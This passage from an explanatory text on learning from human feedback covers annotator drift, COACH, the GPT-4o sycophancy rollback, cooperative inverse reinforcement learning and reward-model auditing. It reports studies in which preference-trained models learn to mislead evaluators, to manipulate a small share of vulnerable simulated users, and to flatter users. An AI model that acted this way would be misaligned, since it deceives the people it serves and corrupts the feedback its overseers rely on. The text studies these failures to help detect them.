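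The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided the squares but took a long route, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long route. The table gives the marks for the first step of that round, which was the same for every worker.

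| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People therefore tended to praise the same step if they had seen a worse dog and to punish it if they had not. This test is cleaner than watching someone train a real learner over a long session, where praise might fall only because the trainer was tired.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain the pattern with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

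$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual policy π. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward if it follows π from *s* onward. The advantage is how much better the action is than the learner's normal behaviour.

Suppose a shop values a wrong refund reply at 0, a curt but correct one at 1, and a warm correct one at 2. While the assistant nearly always writes wrong replies, the curt reply's advantage is about 1 − 0 = 1. Once the assistant nearly always writes warm correct replies, the curt reply's advantage is about 1 − 2 = −1. A manager who marks replies by advantage will praise the curt reply in the first month and criticise it in the third, without changing their opinion about refunds. The warm correct reply will also earn less praise as it becomes normal, until its advantage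 is close to zero.

A reward model trained on all these marks would learn from contradictory data. If it averaged the curt reply's marks of 1 and −1, the reply would score 0, the same as a wrong reply. If it learned mainly from recent marks, it might start scoring the warm reply as worthless. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as independent of the learner's policy, can make a robot unlearn good behaviour when the trainer stops praising it.

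Their own method, COACH, feeds the marks directly into the policy update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

This update is the policy-gradient step described earlier, except that the person's mark *f* replaces the difference between the reward and a baseline. If the person judges an action against the learner's usual behaviour, the mark already accounts for the baseline. When the praise fades to zero, the update does too, and the learner keeps what it has learned. The researchers used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot.

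The advantage formula doesn't fit the dog experiment exactly. People who had seen an "alright" dog take the long route twice should have given its next attempt a mark near zero, since it was no better or worse than usual. Instead they gave the lowest average mark of the three groups, although it didn't differ significantly from the mark in the "good" group. Perhaps they expected the dog to improve and punished it for not doing so.

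COACH also depends on how people give feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour under three plausible kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

Comparisons offer some protection against rising expectations that ratings and thumbs-up buttons lack, because the expectations cancel out if they lower the value of both replies equally. A shop that collects ratings for months should therefore record which version of the assistant wrote each reply, and could mix in some replies from the original version to see whether ratings of those replies fall.

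### Training annotators to fit the formula

People may also change their answers deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which annotators adjusted their judgements when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. For example, an annotator who would privately laugh at a rude joke might mark it as unacceptable because they think the assistant shouldn't tell it. The developer might prefer that answer, but it reflects how the annotator thinks the system should behave rather than what the annotator likes.

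Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues teach people to choose in the way the feedback model assumes, whereas the usual approach is to look for a model that describes how people choose.

The experiments use a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose two three-move clips both start six moves from the goal. In the first, the car drives away from the goal and collects two coins, and in the second, it drives straight towards the goal. The usual formula adds up the points within each clip, which gives −3 + 2 = −1 for the first and −3 for the second. It therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip with probability σ(2), or 88%.

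An alternative formula uses regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. From the starting point, the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. After the first clip, the car is nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most −1 + 41 = 40, so its regret is 4. The second clip has no regret. With the same points as before, this formula predicts that people will choose the second clip with probability σ(4), or 98%. If annotators judge by regret but the developer assumes that they add up points, the developer will infer from their votes that coins matter more than they do.

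The researchers tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to a chosen formula:

- Showing people the points total or regret for each clip made them follow either formula closely. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating those numbers requires the reward function that the votes are supposed to reveal.
- Teaching people to use a formula also worked well for both. In a follow-up, however, people who had learned one of the formulas didn't apply it when they moved to a different task, possibly because they were tired.
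- Changing only the question helped in some settings, but not reliably for every formula.

The aim is to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That distinction is clear in a game whose rules fix the value of every coin, but it is harder to check when nobody knows what the annotators value. If the shop trained people to judge replies by their effect on repeat sales, their votes would fit a model of repeat sales better, but the shop couldn't tell from the votes whether the training had clarified people's opinions or replaced them.

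The method currently matters more for robots and games than for chat. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference training for language models treats a reply as a single step, which largely removes the differences between these formulas. They expect the choice to matter more as developers train models on longer tasks.

### Models that learn to win approval

In the experiments above, the system influenced people without being trained to do so. Preference training can produce such influence because it rewards whatever makes people approve. A reply can earn approval by being right or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

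In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people to judge, within a few minutes, whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. They compared answers from before and after preference training. After training, people accepted the model's answers more often, but the answers weren't correct more often. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

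An assistant's approval rating can improve while the quality of its answers stays the same. Suppose half of its answers are wrong, and people approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%, although the assistant is still wrong half the time. The new approvals then enter the next round of training as evidence that the persuasive answers were better.

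The time limit probably made people easier to mislead, and better tools or more time might have helped. But paid annotators usually work under time pressure too. Also, the seven who chose the wrong refund reply hadn't opened a page they could have read in seconds.

Users who rate replies to their own questions may be easier to influence than annotators, because they have a personal stake in the answer. Williams and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users. Training on the simulated users' approval reliably produced manipulative or deceptive replies. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such replies, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Average ratings and small samples of conversations could easily miss this.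 Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Real users may not respond as the simulated ones did, so the study is better evidence that this training can produce manipulation than of how often it does.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A large-scale case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

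OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including more recent data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

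A modest new signal can tip a model toward flattery. Suppose the main reward puts an honest reply 0.3 ahead of a flattering one, while the ratings put the flattering reply 0.5 ahead. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply leads by 0.05 overall. If they have a weight of 0.7, the flattering reply leads by 0.05. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and two replies that were equally likely at the start, the best policy produces the flattering reply 38% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, and nobody outside the company could test its explanation.

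Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had been positive, and the small share of users given the new version in trials had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it decided to go ahead. The user trials were a weak check on sycophancy because, like the new reward, they relied on whether people liked the replies at the time. OpenAI accepted in its first post that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

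OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Volunteers can describe faults in their own words, which they can't do with a thumbs-up, but they may be the users who already like the product most.

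## Is labelling a two-way channel or a data resource?

In the experiments on suggestions, drift and misled evaluators, people's answers depended on what a system had shown them. On the data-resource view, this influence is measurement error that a careful developer can reduce until the labels record what people think independently of the system. On the two-way view, the influence is a normal part of labelling, because people are instructing a system that also affects them.

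### The argument for the two-way view

The case for the two-way view combines claims from several sources:

1. Labels express what people want a system to do, and not only facts about the items.
2. What people express depends on what the task and the system show them.
3. People revise their concepts as they label.
4. A fixed dataset of items and answers therefore misdescribes labelling, because it leaves out what people saw and how their concepts changed.
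5. Designers should therefore manage both directions: what people tell the system, and what the task and the system show people.

The claim about intentions comes from the University of Cambridge lecture, which calls labelling a kind of programming. A thermostat doesn't need labels, because it measures temperature directly. A translation system reproduces choices that human translators made, and those choices would mean nothing without people to make and read them. The lecture's example is EluciDebug, an email program that learns from the folders people drag their messages into. A person who files a message is describing it and also telling the program where to put similar ones.

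But a label can be both an instruction and a measurement. When refund staff mark "60 days" as incorrect, they are telling the assistant not to write it and also reporting a fact that anyone can check on the policy page. So the claim about intentions doesn't refute the data-resource view by itself. Whether that view holds depends more on whether people would have given the same answer if they had seen something else.

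Zhu and Rzeszotarski argue that annotation is a "bilateral, collaborative process" between the researchers who design a task and the annotators who do it. If researchers ask for "a good output" from a chatbot without explaining what the chatbot is for, even a diligent annotator has to guess. If annotators paste in ChatGPT's answers after the researchers told them not to, clearer instructions may not help. Both cases produce bad data, and researchers can easily blame the annotators for both. But both parties in this account are human, so it supports only the part of the claim that concerns the task.

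In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) describes two paths between the model and the person. On the first, software selects some of the model's outputs, turns them into something a person can understand and displays them. On the second, the person explores the display and gives feedback. Shi argues that alignment researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the feedback. The paper reports no new experiment, so the evidence for this effect comes from other studies, such as those on layouts and suggestions.

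Experiments on concept evolution support the claim that people revise their concepts. The lecture lists concept evolution separately from concept drift, in which labels change over time for other reasons, for example if the shop extended its refund period.

The recommendation to manage both directions is closest to the work of Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024). In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, they reviewed 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and found that researchers mostly treat alignment as a static, one-way process of making AI systems fit human goals. Their framework adds a second process, "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. The framework covers much more than labelling, but they count annotation as an interaction between people and AI in which the response is delayed.

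A literature review can show what researchers have neglected, but not that managing both directions produces better models, and the argument doesn't establish this either. Every dataset leaves something out, and one that omits the annotator's screen and history may still be good enough. The recommendation follows only if those omissions change the labels enough to matter and the harm they do outweighs the effort of managing them.

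### A test that could separate the two views

Let *x* be an item and *y* a person's answer. Let *m* be the model whose outputs or suggestions the person sees, *g* the instructions, and *h* the person's history of earlier items and answers. In its strict form, the data-resource view requires

$$P(y \mid x, m, g, h) = P(y \mid x)$$

for every model, set of instructions and history. The two-way view predicts that the probability on the left will change when *m*, *g* or *h* changes, even though the item stays the same.

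To test the effect of history, the shop could randomly divide its annotators into two groups. One group would first read replies from an early, clumsy version of the assistant, and the other from the latest version. Both would then judge the same new replies. Suppose each group makes 200 independent judgements, and the first approves 60% of the replies and the second 45%. The gap of 15 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with scripted dogs was a test of this kind, while the experiments on layouts and on GPT-4's suggestions varied the task and the model. All of them found differences, so the strict data-resource view is false for those tasks.

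One can defend a weaker version of the data-resource view by counting the model, instructions and history as part of the item. Labels would then measure how people respond to an item in a given context. This works well for instructions, which a developer can hold fixed, but less well for the model, because training changes it. The labels that train the next version of the assistant can't include people's reactions to that version, because it doesn't exist yet.

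The test also doesn't detect a model's influence on which items get labelled. In Crayons, an image tool described in the Cambridge lecture, a person paints over the parts of a picture that show an object, such as a hand. The tool trains a model as the person paints and overlays its predictions on the picture, so the person can concentrate on the areas it gets wrong. The model strongly affects which pixels receive labels, but a pixel on a thumb is part of a hand whatever the model predicts. *P*(*y* | *x*) can therefore be perfectly stable even though the collection of items depends on the model. Collecting on-policy data has the same effect on preference datasets. A developer who finds that answers are stable should still check whether the labelled items resemble those the system will receive in use.

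A change in people's answers also doesn't show which answers are better. If the seven annotators who preferred reply B had opened the policy page, most would probably have switched to A, and their later votes would have been more accurate.

### Feedback as a cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the two-way view a formal version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from someone's behaviour, and it usually assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were learning from them. The cooperative version is a game with two players, a person and a robot. In each state *s*, the person takes an action $a^H$, the robot takes an action $a^R$, and both receive the same reward:

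$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

The person knows θ, which represents what they value. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the person act. Because both players receive the same reward, each has a reason to help the robot learn. The person may choose an action that teaches well even if another would be slightly better by itself, and the robot may ask a question or wait before doing anything that could be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person who only demonstrates the best behaviour can do worse in this game than one who demonstrates in order to teach.

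The game treats labels as instructions and lets each side respond to the other. But θ never changes, and the person knows it from the start, so the game can't represent people who work out what they want while labelling. Someone who holds the data-resource view could accept the whole model and describe θ as the fixed fact that the labels measure.

Assuming that people are teaching also carries a risk. Suppose the shop's manager shows the assistant one sample reply, which can be either curt and correct or warm and correct. The assistant considers it equally likely that she cares only about correctness or that she wants warmth as well. If she wants warmth, she will choose the warm reply. If she cares only about correctness and isn't thinking about teaching, she will choose either one with probability one half.

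After a warm sample, an assistant that reads her literally gives "wants warmth" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. An assistant that assumes she is teaching gives it a probability of 1, because a teacher who cared only about correctness would have chosen the curt reply to avoid giving the wrong impression.

If the manager picked the warm reply by chance, the second assistant is now certain of a preference she doesn't have. It can never correct this mistake, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The literal assistant still gives the truth a probability of one third. The opposite mismatch, where she is teaching but the assistant reads her literally, does less harm because the assistant still guesses correctly from either sample, though with less confidence when the sample is warm.

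In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan proved that the literal reading is more robust in this kind of shared-reward game, and their experiments with human data supported the result. This matters for products that learn from users' edits, because a system that assumes users are teaching may draw conclusions from everything they left unchanged.

### A limit on what feedback can carry

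In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) asks how much a system could learn from people's feedback if it interpreted that feedback perfectly. In Cao's model, what a person wants (*U*) leads to a judgement (*H*), which leads to the recorded feedback (*Y*). Information about *U* can be lost at each step but never gained. The feedback therefore carries no more information about *U* than a capacity *C*, which is the smaller of how much the person can take into account when judging and how much they can express.

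Suppose the person wants one of *M* equally likely things, each requiring a different response, and the context gives no clue which. A standard result called Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate. If every wrong guess costs at least δ, the expected loss satisfies

$$\text{loss} \ge \delta\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

with *C* in bits. For example, with 1,024 possibilities, $\log_2 M$ is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the system must be wrong at least half the time. To be wrong only 10% of the time, it would need at least 8 bits.

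The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more labels of the same kind can't lower this minimum. The system can learn from a larger dataset exactly how people's answers relate to their wishes, but the extra data can't supply information missing from a new person's answer.

This conclusion depends on the system receiving one answer for each new target. If ten people give separate answers about the same thing, their combined answers may carry far more than 4 bits. The shop has one refund policy, so the shop can combine votes about that policy. But if none of the voters has read the policy page, their combined votes contain no information about the correct date.

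Cao's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it leaves measuring these capacities to future work. The minimum also applies to a constructed set of 1,024 equally likely options. The real problem is easier, because a pretrained language model can already predict fairly well what customers usually want. Cao also argues that once a system has absorbed the useful information, further training will start to fit it to quirks in how people give feedback. That would be consistent with reports of sycophancy, though other explanations fit those reports too.

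The channel in this model runs only from the person to the system, and each answer is independent of earlier ones. The result therefore supports designing questions and screens carefully, but it isn't evidence that the system changes people's answers.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) derives a limit for messages from a more capable sender, such as an AI model, to a receiver that can track fewer distinctions, such as a person. If the sender distinguishes five kinds of situation and the receiver only two, the gap is $\log_2(5/2)$, or about 1.3 bits, so the sender needs 2 whole bits per step. With less, the receiver will treat some situations alike even though the sender knows they call for different actions. Nixon's experiments used small simulated environments, not human receivers. Nixon's limit and Cao's cover opposite directions, but together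 they don't give a theory of the loop, because neither describes how a message in one direction changes the next message in the other.

### Tools that manage both directions

Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built a labelling tool called Mocha to help people refine their concepts while they train a model. With restaurant reviews, it works as follows:

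1. A person labels sentences as being about price, service, environment or products.
2. After every ten labels, Mocha suggests labels for other sentences, using readable rules that fit the person's choices. For example, it may infer that "delicious" or "good" indicates a product.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, writes new sentences that fit the rule but probably deserve another label, such as "Breakfast was good but overpriced".
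4. Mocha shows the changed words in black and the unchanged words in grey. The person accepts or rejects the proposed label, and Mocha retrains its model.

The new sentence shows a flaw in the rule and also makes the person decide whether a complaint about an overpriced breakfast is about the product, the price or both.

Eighteen people tried three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each. One version generated new sentences without the rules, another used the rules, and the third used the rules and highlighted the changes. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that Mocha made annotation significantly more efficient and helped the model learn what people intended. Participants said it helped them understand both the model and the data.

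All three versions generated new examples and retrained the model while people worked, so the study compared two-way tools with each other and not with labelling a fixed dataset. Participants also followed their own interpretations of the labels, so there was no outside standard for whether their revised concepts were better. Because GPT-4o proposed labels for the new sentences, some of the agreement between participants and the model may have come from participants accepting those proposals.

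Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried a slower method they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowdworkers described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product. Afterwards they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, marked which parts of their identity were relevant and explained why. The researchers later interviewed five of them.

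Some participants changed their minds. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude fluent second-language speakers. A dataset with only the first rating would not have recorded this. Participants also drew on different parts of their identity for different texts, which a fixed list of demographic facts wouldn't show.

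These results show that reflection can change people's answers, but not how often it does or whether the new answers make better training data. The study had no comparison group and trained no model. The researchers wrote the texts to contain obvious cues about gender and asked people to think about their identities before rating anything. The task may therefore have created some of the connections people reported.

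The clearest measured benefit comes from Assess MS, a medical project in the Cambridge lecture. Neurologists watched videos of people with multiple sclerosis performing standard movements and scored their impairment from 0 to 4, but they often disagreed. The researchers couldn't use crowdworkers, who lacked the expertise, and patient confidentiality prevented them from averaging over many experts. They also couldn't correct for each neurologist's bias, because the neurologists' scoring changed as they learned.

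The researchers changed the task instead. They had neurologists sort small, overlapping sets of videos from better to worse, then used TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, to infer the rest of the order. In a test with eight neurologists and 40 videos, sorting took 54 minutes less on average than comparing videos in pairs, and the neurologists agreed with each other more. According to the lecture, the new labels improved the algorithm's accuracy by 10%.

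Asking about the videos that would give TrueSkill the most information worked badly, because those videos were very similar and hard to tell apart. A developer who considers only what the system needs to learn would choose those questions. The project's aim was still a consistent measurement of a patient's condition, which is the right aim under the data-resource view, and it came closer to that aim by taking into account how the task affected the neurologists.

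### Stable labels and independent measurement

The two-way view seems least convincing for simple perceptual labels. Most people will label a clearly written 7 as a 7, whatever screen they use and whatever they labelled before. Part of this stability comes from leaving out ambiguous digits, as MNIST does, so it is limited to clear ones. A fixed dataset of clear digits still suits a machine that will mostly read clear digits.

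Besides perceptual labels, the Cambridge lecture describes judgements that rely on expertise, common human experience or an individual's own wishes. Labels of personal wishes are the hardest to treat as fixed facts. People may not be able to report their feelings consistently, so developers often use clicks and purchases instead. But this behaviour can also depend on the system, since some people click irrelevant links to disguise their search history.

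A more serious objection is that nobody can measure a system's progress with labels that the system has influenced. Suppose the shop's staff approved 70% of the assistant's replies in January and 85% in June. The assistant may have improved, or the staff may have become less strict. To find out, the shop could ask the staff to rate January's replies again, mixed in with June's, without saying which are which. If they now approve 80% of the January replies, the assistant has improved by 5 points on their current standard, and the other 10 points of the increase come from the change in standard.

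People who hold the two-way view can accept this objection and keep their position. They can collect labels interactively for training and use blind labels, like those that check the shop's grader, for testing. No label is free of every influence, because somebody has to write the question, but for testing it is enough that the model under test didn't influence the label.

### What the two-way approach costs

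Participants in the study by Arzberger and colleagues were paid £9 an hour and spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts, which comes to £2.40 per text. That is within the range Lambert gives for human comparisons, but the method is slow. At that rate, one judgement on each of 100,000 texts would take about 27,000 hours, although the time per text would fall if people did the introductory exercises only once.

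The work can also be emotionally difficult. Some participants returned to painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages, and others gave very short answers, which the researchers interpret as a way of withdrawing. Detailed answers about identity can also make people easier to identify, even without their names. Arzberger and colleagues therefore suggest saving the method for high-stakes or contested questions, so the shop would not need it to check a refund period.

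For cheaper forms of help, such as suggested labels, the Cambridge lecture offers a rule that comes from work on a tool that guesses units in spreadsheets. Let $P_u$ be the chance that a person makes an error without help and $R_u$ the effort of fixing it, and let $P_i$ and $R_i$ be the same quantities for the tool's errors. The tool saves effort if

$$P_i R_i < P_u R_u$$

If the tool's errors are no harder to fix than the person's, the tool only has to make fewer errors than the person. But the rule assumes that people notice and fix every error, and in the experiments on suggested labels, people often accepted the tool's mistakes.

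### When the system steers its own judges

The most worrying objection is that a system able to change people's answers can improve its score by doing so. This danger exists whichever view a developer holds, but a programme of "aligning humans to AI" could make such changes look like progress. Shen and colleagues' definition includes helping people to criticise AI systems as well as adapt to them. But it can be hard to tell from the labels alone whether someone has learned to understand a system or just to put up with it.

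Suppose the shop's assistant tends to write replies of 300 words, and the manager prefers 100. Each month, training shortens the replies by 10% of the gap, while the manager gets used to long replies and raises her preferred length by 30% of the gap. The gap shrinks by 40% a month, so any measure of agreement will improve quickly. The two eventually meet at 250 words, after the manager has moved 150 words and the assistant only 50.

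Tools that help annotators can also steer them. Shi describes DxHF, which uses a language model to split two replies into claims, fade the less relevant ones and link those that correspond. For the refund question, it could place "30 days" beside "60 days", which might prompt annotators to check the policy. But if the language model left out the date or judged it irrelevant, annotators who relied on the summary would be more likely to miss it. They can reduce this risk by opening the full text, which DxHF allows.

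Treating labels as a fixed resource wouldn't stop the system from influencing people's standards, and it would make that influence harder to notice, because a developer who assumes the standards are stable has no reason to check them. Managing both directions safely means limiting how the system can influence people. Showing annotators the policy page gives them evidence they can judge for themselves, but rewarding the assistant whenever they adopt its opinion trains it to persuade them whether or not it is right. A developer can use the two-way view to decide what people should see without making changes in their opinions part of the training objective.

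### When each view serves better

The data-resource view works well when people can check the answer, when changes to the screen or the model barely affect that answer, and when the labels will serve as a test. It suits refund periods and clearly written digits. It also has well-developed methods for sampling and estimating error, whereas the two-way view is supported mostly by small studies and formal models that each cover part of the process.

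The two-way view works better when people are still deciding what a category means, when the model changes during the project, or when the label depends on the labeller's own purposes. It suits labelling the tone of the shop's replies, because the manager may not know how much sympathy is too much until she has read 50 of them. Collecting all the labels before she has read any would fix a standard she is likely to abandon.

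A developer who is unsure which case applies can run the randomised test on a few hundred items before paying for the full dataset. It also costs little to store, with every label, the instructions, the model version, any suggestion shown on screen and the order in which the labeller saw the items. If the answers turn out to depend on one of these, the developer can collect only the affected labels again.

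## Checking that the objective matches what people meant

A developer can start checking before training anything, because the votes already show which kinds of reply people rewarded.

### Auditing the votes

The simplest audit compares chosen and rejected replies on features that a program can count. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes one set of 1,000 medical comparisons in which the chosen replies averaged 221 tokens and the rejected ones 235, so training on those votes would not teach a reward model to favour longer replies. In another set, the chosen replies were longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did. A reward model could learn to identify many of those chosen replies from punctuation alone.

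Counting only finds features that somebody thought to count. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let a program find the features:

1. It turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair.
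3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The first three steps don't use the votes, so the shop could run them on its replies before paying for any. They show what a model could learn from a dataset, since votes can reveal a preference for warmth only if the replies differ in warmth. For example, annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

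The fourth step shows what people rewarded. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
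| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The sustainability result shows why a developer should read some of the pairs behind each number. Three quarters of these annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The rejected replies often brought up sustainability where it didn't belong, such as in answer to a question about outfits for a formal event. But a reward model could learn to mark down replies that mention sustainability even when the user asks about it.

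*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers written principles from votes. A language model reads pairs of replies and proposes rules that would explain each vote, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules, tests one from each group by having a model apply it across the dataset, and keeps the rules that best reproduce the votes. Choosing the "overly lengthy" reply matched 57% of the votes in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, and the rule applied to about 97% of pairs. Choosing the reply with a numbered list matched 73% of the relevant votes in AlpacaEval, a smaller dataset, but applied to only 12% of its pairs. Preferring neutrality to information matched 58% of the relevant votes in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena, so a developer who mixed the two datasets would train on conflicting votes.

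Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten from inverse constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 from inverse constitutional AI. Inverse constitutional AI also didn't identify the votes against refusals. Each method found features that the other missed, so a developer could reasonably run both.

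Neither method can show why people voted as they did. Features that occur together are also hard to separate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which reports an earlier audit using 24 features chosen in advance, cautions that its separate estimates for explicit and implicit agreement with the user may be unreliable for this reason.

The shop's bigger problem is that an audit of its votes could easily fail to show that replies with the wrong refund period win, because "30 days" and "60 days" are so similar as text. The audit would probably show that warm replies win. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

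### Testing the reward model

After fitting a reward model, developers usually measure its held-out accuracy, which is how often its scores match votes it wasn't trained on. Suppose the shop holds back 100 pairs like the one about the boots, each with the same seven-to-three vote for the warm reply. A reward model that always scores the warm reply higher matches 700 of the 1,000 votes, or 70%. No model could do better, because three votes on every pair go the other way. A reward model that always scores the correct reply higher would match only 30%, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would reject it.

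Refund staff then check the same 100 pairs against the policy page and choose the reply with the right refund period. The first reward model scores the other reply higher every time. This shows that the votes were a poor guide to accuracy, but not why the model failed. Its scores might not have depended on the refund period, or it might have detected the error and given more weight to warmth.

The shop can distinguish these explanations by copying 100 replies and changing only the refund period in each copy. If the version with the correct period scores higher in about 50 pairs, the reward model isn't using the period. If it scores higher in 95, the model can recognise the correct period but gives more weight to warmth. If it scores higher in only 5, the model has probably learned that customers like longer periods. The reward model's input has to include the policy page. Otherwise, a result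 near 50 could mean that the model lacked the information to identify the correct period.

Changing only the tone is harder than changing a number. *RATE* (2024) gives an example in which a language model made a lukewarm film review negative, then made the negative version positive. The original complained of "a jumble of subplots", but the second rewrite described "a rich tapestry of subplots", so the film's faults disappeared along with the negative tone. The method compares the two rewrites with each other because the language model's habits affect both of them but not the original. This removes some of the distortion, but a person should still read a sample of the edits.

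Automatic checks can reject the worst edits. To test for a length bias, *DynaCF* (2026) shortens a chosen reply only when it is the longer of the two, and requires the edited text to overlap enough with the original. For structured material such as mathematics and code, it also requires the edit to keep every number. The shop would want the rule about numbers for its tone edits, since a rewrite that dropped "30 days" would test the effect of the missing detail as well as the tone. Removing a feature seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model scored simple rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one. A method that first located the evidence for the feature raised the score for removals to 9.3.

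Developers need these tests even if the votes pass an audit. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the reward model's scores already correlated with length (0.34) before the researchers trained it on their own pairs.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same questions. The first widely used one was *RewardBench* (2024), the test used in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a policy.

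*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. In most categories, the reward model scores one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The table shows how the researchers established which replies were right, and the scores of the model with the highest average (84.1) in their results.

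| Category | What a right reply does | How the researchers identified it | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | Two language models agreed | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the rule | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses appropriately | Written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 |
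| Focus | Answers the question asked | Wrong replies answered an altered question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Gives any of several right answers | Manual check | 81.2 |

The ties category has its own scoring. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones. Otherwise, training could push a policy towards just one of the right colours.

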